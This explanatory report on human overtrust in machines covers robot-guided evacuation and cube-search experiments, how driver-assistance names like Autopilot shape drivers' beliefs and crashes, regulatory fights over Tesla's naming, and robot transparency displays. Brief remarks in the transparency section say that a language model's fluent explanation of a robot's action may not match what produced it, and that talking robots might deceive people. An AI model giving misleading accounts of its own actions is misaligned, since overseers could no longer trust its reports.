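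In 15 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues describe this as "a trend toward assisting the robot", because the difference from the other participants was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Some of the participants in the 15 trials mentioned a bomb only in the interview afterwards, so some may not have thought of it before they opened the door.

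The word "overtrust" is hard to apply to these participants. Booth and colleagues define it as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk, but they count every time the robot got in as overtrust. Someone who suspects a bomb and holds the door anyway doesn't have that belief. Booth and colleagues suggest that these students may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since the dormitories had staff and a security guard. Another participant said she let the robot in only so she could share the video on Snapchat.

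The experiment also did not test how often the same students would have opened the door for a human stranger. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People may be careless about letting in both robots and humans.

### An attentive robot that gives wrong answers

How much people rely on a robot can depend on its manner as well as its performance. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search an outdoor area for cubes, taking turns with a robotic dog that a hidden researcher controlled. For half of the students, the dog was good at finding useful cubes, and for the other half it found only one. Within each half, the dog either followed the student and reacted to their successes and disappointments, or kept its distance and ignored them.

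Each student then solved nine visual reasoning puzzles. The dog pointed to an answer before the student chose one, and on five of the harder puzzles its answer was wrong. The researchers measured how often students chose the dog's wrong answer.

If the dog had been good at finding cubes, its attentiveness made no clear difference to how often students followed its wrong answers. If it had been bad at finding them, students followed its wrong answers more often when it had been attentive, and did so about as often as students who had worked with a competent dog. In interviews, 68% of students whose incompetent dog had been attentive described a high level of trust in it, compared with 30% of those whose incompetent dog had ignored them. Some saw its mistakes as similar to their own, and others took its social behaviour as a sign that it was sophisticated.

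The effect on behaviour was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035 for the combined effect of competence and attentiveness), while the effect on trust questionnaires was much clearer. The researchers told students that the dog was still learning and might be wrong, but the students got no feedback on the puzzles and had nothing to lose by following its advice. Their trust also had low functional specificity, because finding cubes and following someone around are poor evidence that a robot can solve reasoning puzzles.

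Manor and colleagues see attentiveness as a way to preserve trust in robots that make occasional errors. They suggest that a warehouse robot arm could lean towards a worker, look at them and make cheerful gestures. The safety benefit is doubtful, because the gestures would raise the worker's trust without preventing the arm's errors.

### Whether following a robot shows overtrust

In a column for Communications of the ACM, Wagner and two co-authors define overtrust of robots as misunderstanding a risk by underestimating how likely the robot is to fail, how much harm a failure would do, or both. By this definition, someone who followed the robot in the staged fire because they assumed the university would keep them safe was not overtrusting it, since they had judged the risk correctly.

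Robinette and his colleagues considered this possibility themselves. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also suggested that participants may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Wagner reports that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. This problem is hard to avoid because ethics boards are unlikely to approve an experiment that puts people in real danger. Salem and colleagues add that even if the danger were real, participants might feel safe because they know a university has approved the study.

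The dormitory experiment is the best evidence against this objection because its participants had no experimenter to rely on. The staged fire experiment also provided some direct evidence of mistaken beliefs. Most of its participants later said that they had followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because nobody could or would program it to lead people astray. People sometimes invent reasons for their actions afterwards, but these answers fit the definition of overtrust well.

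Politeness is harder to rule out as an explanation, even outside a laboratory. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which players could see a brick of the highest possible value. When a humanoid robot pointed to a brick they could not see, about 30% took that one instead, although it could not be worth more. The researchers attribute this mainly to overtrust but accept that the players may have been trying to be kind to the robot. Students at the dormitory may also have felt that it would be rude to shut the door.

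Participants in the staged fire may also have had little other information about how to get out. They had come in through a doorway with exit signs, but few of them noticed the signs, and the smoke was in the hallway they had used, so it was reasonable to leave by another route. A robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room may still be able to lead people to an exit, especially if it is labeled "Emergency Guide Robot". This does not explain why anyone would follow the robot towards a dark, blocked room, but only six people faced that choice.

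The robot may have kept people from noticing the alternatives. In 2022, Washburn and colleagues had students deliver packages around a university library with a robot that stopped beside an emergency exit. Of the 14 individuals or groups whose robot communicated only with simple sounds, 6 later said they had noticed the exit, compared with none of the 6 whose robot spoke. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance, but a distracting effect would explain why people watching a brightly lit robot missed an exit sign.

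People who follow a faulty robot out of politeness are in the same immediate danger as people who believe it is right, but the two groups need different remedies. Better information about the robot's limits could help people who think it cannot be wrong. It would do little for people who already doubt the robot and obey it anyway, as many of Salem's participants seem to have done.

### When people stop relying on a robot

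In other experiments, people did lose trust in a robot after it failed. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two experiments in which 235 people, recruited online, had to escape a virtual maze. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit, some took a roundabout route, and some stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In one experiment, participants earned a bonus for escaping quickly, and in the other they had to get out within a time limit to survive in the simulation.

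Poor guidance led to a 53% drop in reported trust. Participants who said they trusted the robot were also much more likely to choose it, with a correlation of 0.745. But they rated their trust after choosing, so some may have answered in a way that justified their choice.

People's trust also depended on whether they recognised the robot's failure. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others watched a robot repeatedly collide with a wall and didn't understand that it had failed. The researchers left these failures out of the main experiments, so the drop in trust applies only to mistakes that people could easily recognise.

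Obvious failures also put people off in the library experiment. All three people who saw the robot nudge an emergency exit door thought it was malfunctioning, and nobody opened the door. But nobody opened it when the robot waited quietly either, and several participants did not know what the robot was asking them to do. The experiment is weak evidence that people resist a robot's risky requests, because the robot never made a clear one.

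The timing of the error may explain much of the difference between the maze and the staged fire. People in the maze decided in advance whether to use the robot again for the same job it had just done badly. People in the fire had to decide quickly, and the robot was doing a different job. The Georgia Tech Research Institute researchers suggest that under time pressure the robot may have become an authority figure. Only mistakes during the emergency made participants question the robot. Similarly, Wagner reports that in online versions of the evacuation, the timing of a robot's apology or promise after a mistake changed its effect.

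The change of job cannot be the whole explanation, because students who had worked with the incompetent, inattentive dog relied on it less for a completely different task. But they had time to think and could try to solve the puzzles themselves. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that danger may make people rely on a robot more, partly because relying on it lets them share responsibility for the outcome. The low realism scores in the staged fire count against this explanation, because they suggest that participants did not feel in much danger.

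Other people can also reduce a robot's influence. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that in simulation experiments, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, found only one other team that had tested a physical robot in an evacuation with human participants. About 12% of them followed that robot, far fewer than in the staged fire.

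Wagner warns that laboratory results may not hold in a real emergency. Physical tests are difficult to run and have stayed small. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) used one with 14 people, mainly to predict how evacuees move. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) proposes virtual reality for testing more of the possible causes of overtrust, but the different results in the maze and the staged fire suggest that people may behave differently in a simulation.

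Ullrich and colleagues studied automation complacency by asking 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day, they could go on safari or make a dull trip to a village to check by phone whether the robot had fed the cat. The robot worked almost perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed for three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner had not checked. As successful feedings added up, participants' trust rose quickly and they checked less often. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other owners had little or only temporary effect.

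## Product names, drivers' beliefs and crashes

The driver of a partly automated car, like the owner of the cat-feeding robot, has to keep checking a machine that almost always works. Before their first trip, drivers know the system mainly from its name and advertising. Regulators in several countries have called some of these names misleading. It is harder to tell whether the names also cause crashes.

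### What the driver has to do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). At Level 2, called partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises constantly. Most Level 2 systems combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows for a vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver can stop watching until it signals them to take over. The two levels may feel the same for many miles, but at Level 2 the driver has to notice when something is wrong.

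Systems within Level 2 also differ. Tesla's Autopilot requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Cadillac's Super Cruise lets them take their hands off on certain mapped motorways, while a camera checks that they are looking at the road. The 2018 version of Super Cruise could not change lanes or take evasive action, and it could hand control back to the driver without advance notice, according to *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020). Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also a Level 2 system, despite its name.

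### A survey of five names

After a Tesla driver died in a crash in Florida in 2016, Christopher Hart of the US National Transportation Safety Board worried that the name "Autopilot" would lead drivers to think they "need not pay any attention to the driving task". Pilots supervise an aircraft's autopilot, so the name is accurate for anyone who knows how pilots use one, but many drivers may not know this.

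In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) tested how drivers understood five product names. Teoh works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In 2018, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked each about two names chosen at random from Autopilot, Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and ProPilot Assist (Nissan). They asked whether it would be safe to do various things while the system was on, without describing the systems or saying who made them.

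According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. Six percent thought it would be safe to take a nap, compared with 3% for the others. Autopilot had the highest figure for every activity in the survey, and the figures for the other four differed less from one another.

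About 800 people answered questions about each name, so the 15-point gap on hands-off driving is far too large to be chance. Because the names were assigned at random, the people asked about Autopilot should not have been more trusting to begin with. But some respondents probably recognised Autopilot as Tesla's and remembered what they had heard about it, so a new name with a similar meaning might have had a weaker effect.

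Respondents' beliefs also did not match how the systems worked. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, yet more people thought this was safe with Autopilot than with Super Cruise. Even for the more modest names, up to a third of respondents thought hands-off driving would be safe. Teoh accepts that a name cannot teach people how to use a system, but argues that it should not mislead them.

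### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

Most of Teoh's respondents had never used such a system and had only its name to judge by. Singer and Jenness gave people much more information in an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity. They recruited 90 drivers from the Washington, DC area who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. All of them drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its logos covered. Half were told the system was called "DriveAssist" and half were told it was called "AutonoDrive". They learned about it from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road.

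Both versions contained the same important safety information, and neither contained anything false. The DriveAssist materials emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials emphasised what the system could do and how much work it would save. The DriveAssist guide had a photograph of a driver with their hands in their lap, near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive guide, the driver was smiling with their hands behind their head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video spoke energetically for most of it but read the system's limits quickly and flatly.

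After this introduction, 88 of the 90 participants correctly answered that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. Participants also rated how likely the car was to control its speed and stay in its lane in 18 situations, and to avoid a crash in another eight. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in seven of the 18 situations and in all eight possible crashes. That is 15 significant differences in 26 tests, where one or two would be expected by chance. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat, talk on a phone or drive faster than usual while using the system.

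Participants then drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway and answered many of the same questions again. The groups now differed significantly in only five of the 18 situations and three of the eight possible crashes. The AutonoDrive group's answers about possible crashes had not changed significantly. The gap on possible crashes had narrowed because the DriveAssist group had become more confident in five of the eight. The share of that group who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

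Singer and Jenness suggest that a pleasant drive raised people's opinion of the whole system, including abilities the drive had not tested. They contrast this with a simulator experiment in which Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people accurate, incomplete or incorrect descriptions of adaptive cruise control. Over three drives, beliefs in all the groups became more accurate. People whose description had left out the system's problems trusted it least by the end, so overselling a system may also be bad for its maker. On real roads, however, drivers can drive a long way before a situation exposes a false belief, and that situation may be dangerous.

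The table shows further differences between the two groups. The first two rows come from the questionnaire after the drive, and the rows on hands and feet come from video of four two-minute stretches of the drive.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the system does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
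| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Said the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

Super Cruise allows hands-off driving, so the difference in hand position shows greater confidence but not misuse. The study tested safety more directly when the car reached the end of the mapped road and handed back control without warning. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. The researchers' main analysis used a limit of four seconds, in which a car at 60 mph travels about 107 metres, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). Both results are hard to interpret because a researcher in the passenger seat often told slow participants to take over, and some may have been waiting for this instruction.

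The experiment also cannot show how much the name mattered, because the name, the pictures and the tone of the training all changed together. Separating their effects would require at least four groups, with each name paired with each style of training. Singer and Jenness point out that the AutonoDrive group overestimated the system even though many of its members thought the name was exaggerated. They suggest that branding may influence even people who can see that it is misleading. Alternatively, people may have discounted the name but still been influenced by the photograph of a relaxed driver.

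Some experimental evidence suggests that introductory materials can affect crashes, at least in simulation. Singer and Jenness describe a German study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) in which drivers read material that encouraged or discouraged trust in a Level 3 system. Those who read the encouraging version looked away from the road for longer, responded more slowly when the system handed back control in a dangerous situation, and were more likely to crash. The study did not test product names, and drivers using Level 3 systems are allowed to look away from the road.

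### What regular users believe

Regular users have had longer to learn a system's limits than the participants in either American study. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 owners who routinely used Super Cruise, Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist, about 200 for each. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli later published the survey in a journal as *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024). All three groups said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted. Many also said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

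| System | Drivers in Teoh's survey who thought hands-off driving was safe | Does the maker allow hands-off driving? | Regular users comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise | 33% or fewer | Yes, on mapped motorways | 53% |
| Autopilot | 48% | No | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% or fewer | No | 12% |

Product names alone don't easily explain what users believed. Super Cruise users were more than four times as likely as ProPILOT Assist users to be comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, even though Teoh's respondents reacted to the two names in much the same way. Super Cruise users also had a higher figure than Autopilot users. That order is less certain, because with about 200 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points. But if names alone determined beliefs, Autopilot users would have had the highest figure,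 so even a tie would be hard to explain.

The systems' designs are a better explanation for drivers' beliefs about Super Cruise. Its users can drive for long periods with their hands off the wheel, which may make the car seem more independent than it is. ProPILOT Assist requires drivers to hold the wheel and lets them adjust the steering without switching off lane centring, so they may feel that they are still driving. Autopilot's lane centring switches off when the driver steers, and Super Cruise's pauses until the driver stops steering.

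Advertising and who buys each car could also contribute. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. Most Super Cruise users were over 50, and most Super Cruise and Autopilot users were men. ProPILOT Assist users were more evenly divided by age and sex. People who want to drive hands-free may also choose a car that allows it. Mueller and colleagues conclude that design appears to affect what users believe and do, but they warn that the three groups of owners differ.

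The name may still account for part of the gap between Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist, since both require hands on the wheel. IIHS thinks "Autopilot" implies a more capable system than Tesla provides, while "ProPILOT Assist" suggests a system that helps the driver. But the survey cannot separate the effect of the name from the effects of differences in steering and ownership.

The 53%, 42% and 12% also don't measure how many users misunderstood their role, because someone can know that they are supposed to watch the road and still feel comfortable not watching it. Nearly all of Singer and Jenness's participants knew that they had to watch the road, including those who greatly overestimated what the car could do.

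### Crashes involving Autopilot

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, examined how drivers used Autopilot in real crashes. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. Investigators excluded 489 because there was too little information, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. They identified three types of crash among the remaining 467.

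| Type of crash | Number | Share of the 467 |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to | 211 | 45% |
| The car left a slippery road, for example in the wet | 145 | 31% |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 | 24% |

These crashes suggest several problems with drivers' mental models. Drivers in the frontal crashes may have trusted the car to stop by itself. Those on slippery roads were using Autopilot in conditions that Tesla advised against, either because they didn't know the advice or ignored it. Drivers who accidentally switched off the steering may have been right about what Autopilot could do but wrong about whether it was on. They needed a clearer signal of what the car was doing, and a more modest product name probably wouldn't have helped them.

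NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence by doing so much of the driving and being easy to switch on, but that its checks on the driver's attention were too weak. NHTSA said this mismatch led to "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which resulted in misuse and avoidable crashes. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and acknowledged that the existing controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

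The frontal crashes are good evidence that many drivers were not paying attention, because an attentive driver would have had time to react. They are weaker evidence about what those drivers believed, because some may have known that Autopilot could miss an obstacle and looked at their phones anyway, as people do in ordinary cars. NHTSA drew its conclusion about drivers' expectations from crash records, tests of the cars, comparisons with other makers' systems and the judgement of its human factors specialists.

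A count of crashes also cannot show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. That would require the number of miles driven with and without it, on similar roads and by similar drivers. The summary attributes the crashes to the combination of a capable system and weak controls, and does not discuss the name. It therefore supports the view that overtrust contributed to crashes, but does not show that the name "Autopilot" caused the overtrust.

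### Rules on names and advertising

European authorities have objected to Tesla's product names for at least ten years. In October 2016, Reuters reported that Germany had asked Tesla to stop using the name "Autopilot" (Fortune, 2016). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had approved the system for use throughout Europe the year before. Its staff were discussing whether the name was appropriate but had no such concerns about the system itself. German officials also sent Tesla owners a letter about the system because, according to Digital Trends, too many people expected it to drive by itself.

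Euro NCAP, which tests the safety of new cars, and the British research centre Thatcham Research later tested Autopilot and concluded that its name "implied a fully automated system where the driver is not required". Autocar Pro's *Tesla removes ‘Full Self-Driving Capability’ from options list* reports that Tesla withdrew that option the next day and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it had caused confusion. Tesla later brought back the name "Full Self-Driving" and, after further criticism, added the word "Supervised".

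In October 2026, Tesla replaced "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" with "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. It also changed its online owner's manuals, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Drops ‘Full Self-Driving’ Name For ‘Assisted Driving’ In Europe*. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as meant to help win approval across the EU. The Netherlands had approved the system in April, and seven other EU countries had followed. A vote on EU-wide approval, planned for October, was postponed until at least December.

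Several authorities had complained about the old name. 中新经纬's *特斯拉欧洲市场放弃“全自动驾驶”，改为“辅助驾驶”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, mentions two. Sweden's consumer protection agency had asked the country's transport agency to assess whether the marketing could make buyers think the car was fully autonomous. Italian officials had written internally that the name and Tesla's promotional material might make users think the car could drive unsupervised.

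Accounts of Germany's part in the change differ. TechRadar's *Germany could force Tesla to ditch its misleading ‘Full Self Driving’ name* presents it as something that Germany urged. The German transport ministry said that Tesla had offered the new name itself, according to a report by the news agency dpa, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *„Assisted Driving“*. Both may be partly true, because the offer was part of a wider agreement. Hesse (2026), in *Teslas Fahrassistent*, reports that Musk spoke with the transport minister, Steffen Bilger, on 9 September. The ministry later told parliament that they had agreed on several points:

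- The system may exceed the speed limit by up to 10%.
- The driver remains fully responsible for driving the car.
- Tesla had offered to replace the old name in Europe.

On 6 October, Bilger announced his support for prompt approval across the EU. German authorities had previously criticized letting the system exceed the speed limit. Germany therefore accepted a feature that could increase the harm from a crash as part of the same agreement that produced a more accurate name.

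In the United States, Tesla still uses the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, took action against the company for false advertising (Supercar Blondie, *Tesla has quietly changed its definition of Full Self Driving*). It filed its accusations in 2022 over both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 it adopted a judge's decision that Tesla's marketing had been misleading, but gave the company time to make changes before any suspension of its licence to sell cars. Tesla has since dropped the name "Autopilot" for its basic system, a change dpa attributes to disputes in court.

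Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government reserve terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. It separately makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The second provision matters because a maker could give a false impression without using a reserved term, for example with a photograph of a driver with their hands behind their head. Tesla has dropped the "Full Self-Driving" name in the UK, according to TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe*.

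China restricts advertising more directly. In April 2025, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving". Tesla had already changed its Chinese product name from "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving" to "Intelligent Assisted Driving". ArenaEV's *Tesla rebrands autonomous driving software in China to drop "FSD"* attributes that change to Chinese requirements. By May 2026 the name was "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China* (2026).

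### Tesla's reply and the effect of a new name

Tesla's main reply to its critics is that it tells drivers what they have to do. According to Carscoops, the company has repeatedly warned customers that the technology does not make a car autonomous. IIHS accepts that the manual clearly called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature". Digital Trends reports that drivers also saw a reminder to stay alert whenever they switched Autopilot on.

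The AAA Foundation experiment supports this reply in that almost everyone who read or heard the instructions understood that they had to watch the road, even when the system was called AutonoDrive. But it also undermines the reply, because many of them still wrongly thought that the car could detect vehicles beside it or avoid certain crashes. A driver who believes this may accept that they have to watch the road and still see little danger in looking away for a moment.

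Tesla also argues that its system is safe in practice. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* reports the company's claim that Teslas using the system had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas in the five European countries that then allowed it. However, drivers choose when to use the system and may switch it off where driving is hardest. They also prevent some of its crashes by taking over. In June 2026, Kirkham and Mannes' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* had already questioned the figures that Tesla used in seeking approval.

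Even an accurate figure would not show that the old name was harmless. Suppose the system, under its old name, had one collision for every four in manual driving. A clearer name might reduce collisions further by keeping more drivers attentive. To find out, researchers would have to compare drivers who use the same system under different names.

Teoh, Singer and Jenness, and Mueller and colleagues did not study a system that was renamed after it was on the road. Tesla has changed names in China and Europe, and its cars already monitor drivers with a camera, so the company could compare how often drivers looked away from the road before and after the change. New buyers would provide the best evidence, because existing owners may keep the beliefs they formed under the old name. The company would also have to account for any changes made at the same time to the software, attention warnings and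 advertising.

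## Robots that display or explain what they are doing

People who work near robots often have to guess what the robots are trying to do. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) describes a 2006 study in which nurses at a US hospital kept looking for reasons for their robots' behaviour and sometimes mistook correct behaviour for an error. A robot could reduce this guesswork by reporting its goals and reasons as it works, on a screen, through a phone or aloud.

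### Turning a robot's plan into a display

*Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) argues that users should be able to ask for accurate information about a robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensor readings and reliability, and about anything unexpected. Some earlier robots alerted the user only when they detected something abnormal in their own behaviour. But a robot may fail to detect its own faults, so the absence of an alert doesn't mean it is working properly.

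The researchers, then at the University of Bath, tested a live display on R5, a small tracked robot that searches an area for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. R5's control program has six goals, called drives, each with a priority and a condition that triggers it. From highest to lowest priority, they are:

1. **Sleep:** shut down for a while to save the battery, but only near an obstacle, where nobody will trip over the robot. This drive starts with a very low priority, which rises over time.
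2. **Protect Motors:** stop and signal for help if the motors draw too much current.
3. **Moving So Look:** scan for obstacles whenever the robot is moving.
4. **Detect Human:** investigate heat that could come from a person.
5. **Emergency Avoid:** back away from a nearby obstacle and turn.
6. **Roam:** explore, steering around anything in the way.

A more urgent drive can interrupt a less urgent one. For instance, if R5 senses heat ahead while roaming, Detect Human takes over.

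The control program sends a message to a server over wifi, with the time in milliseconds, whenever a part of the plan runs, succeeds, fails or reads a sensor. The program ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree and highlights each part as it becomes active. For the public, the researchers hid the lower branches and showed mainly the six drives. Some simplification is unavoidable because the robot may call on parts of its plan thousands of times a minute. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that a developer may need the raw sensor readings to find a fault, while an ordinary user may need only a progress bar. For a swarm of small robots, a display could show the group as a single unit and give averages.

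The robot's designers wrote in a World Economic Forum article (2016) that they wanted the reporting built into its low-level code, "so it has to tell it like it is". R5's display meets this aim because its data come from the same program that chooses the robot's actions.

However, people choose the names of the drives, and a name can mislead. The "Detect Human" drive responds to heat. To confirm that it has found a person, R5 moves and flashes coloured lights to get them to walk around in front of its heat sensor. An animal could pass this test, and an injured person lying still might not.

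The method also requires a plan with named parts, which robots that choose their actions with a trained neural network may not have. A language model can write a fluent explanation of what such a robot did, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the action.

### What people learned from R5's display

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested the display on people who had been told nothing about the robot. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute online video of R5 moving around a pen and meeting a researcher. About half saw a version with the live plan beside the robot. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched R5 in person, and the researchers switched a large monitor on for some periods and off for others.

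Participants then explained in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A researcher who did not know which version each participant had seen marked the answers and gave each participant an understanding score out of 6.

| Measure | Online, robot only | Online, with display | In person, robot only | In person, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
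| Average understanding score (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of its intelligence (out of 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display nearly doubled the understanding score in both experiments, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Part of the gain may have come from reading the labels, since "Detect Human" lighting up was a good clue to what the robot was for. That is still useful to someone who meets an unfamiliar robot. But many people who saw the display misunderstood R5. Even some participants with science or technology degrees suggested that it was looking for certain colours, or might be about to throw something into a bucket.

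The share of online participants who said the robot was thinking rose from 36% to 65% with the display, although Wortham and colleagues had expected it to make people less likely to describe the robot as if it had a mind. They suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy, and that participants were surprised by how many decisions it took. The rise may also have been due to chance, since it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050) and the smaller difference among people who saw the robot in person did not reach it.

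In the in-person experiment, with the display on, 89% of visitors said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but their average score was only 59% of the maximum. The two measures are not directly comparable, because someone can understand what a robot is trying to do without knowing why its lights flash. Still, a person who feels sure that they understand a robot has little reason to find out more. Wortham reports in his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, that average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of his experiments.

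### Phone displays and speaking robots

A large monitor is impractical for most robots, so *Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) uses a phone as the display instead. The user points the phone's camera at R5 and draws a box around it on the screen. The app then tracks the robot and shows its drives beside it in augmented reality (computer graphics laid over a view of the real world). Tapping a drive shows the steps beneath it, so the app can serve both curious visitors and engineers.

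Forty-five people watched R5, about half of them with the app. Those with the app rated the robot more alive, more lively and friendlier, but no more intelligent. They were also no more likely to say it was thinking, which is further evidence that the earlier rise was due to chance. Seventeen of 20 people with the app said they would trust a robot like this in their home, compared with 11 of 20 without it.

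Rotsidis and colleagues count the increase in trust as a benefit. They suggest that the app may have reassured people that R5 was not recording them, but they did not test this. They also did not score how well participants understood the robot, and they quoted only some of the participants' answers. One person with the app wrote that R5 "can understand animals and obstacles", which is far beyond its abilities. R5 is slow and has no sharp edges, so people may have been right to trust it at home, but the same increase in trust would be a problem with a robot that could hurt someone.

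Speech can reach people who are not looking at a screen. In *The Muttering Robot* (Wortham and Rogers, 2017), a robot announced its choice of behaviour aloud, and observers' understanding improved about as much as it had with the visual display. A robot cannot read out thousands of events a minute, so its designers have to select what it reports even more strictly than for a screen. The speech must also keep up when the plan changes. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* describes how to turn a robot's formal plan into ordinary sentences as the robot acts, including when it has to repair or replace the plan.

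The timing and length of an explanation matter too. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi asked 85 people to judge a robot that folded and moved clothes, sometimes with errors or unexpected behaviour. Short explanations given as the robot worked scored highest for transparency, followed by detailed explanations given when it changed its plan.

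Speech may raise people's confidence more than their understanding. Wortham found that people who watched a video of a talking robot were much more likely to say they understood it, and he suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. He also found that people rated the robot as more intelligent and likeable when he gave it a simple bee-like cover, though it behaved almost identically. They seemed to look at the robot more closely and understood it better, but the display helped them less because the cover drew their attention away from it.

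### What the robot is doing, why, and what it expects next

R5's observers only had to watch. An operator who supervises several robots has to decide when to step in, and needs different information. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed a model for the US Army of what such an operator's display should contain. They adapted it from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. Their model has three matching levels of information about the machine:

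- **Level 1:** its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** its reasons for those actions, including the constraints it has taken into account.
- **Level 3:** the outcomes it predicts, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain its predictions are.

These levels are unrelated to the levels of driving automation. Operators do not always need all three. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

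Chen and colleagues expected that a better display would sometimes lower people's trust in a machine, as it should when it makes clear that the machine is unreliable. A display therefore succeeds if operators accept the machine's suggestions when they are right and correctly override them when they are wrong. The researchers also expected extra information to increase workload, since the operator has more to read, though they thought the machine could offset this by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do.

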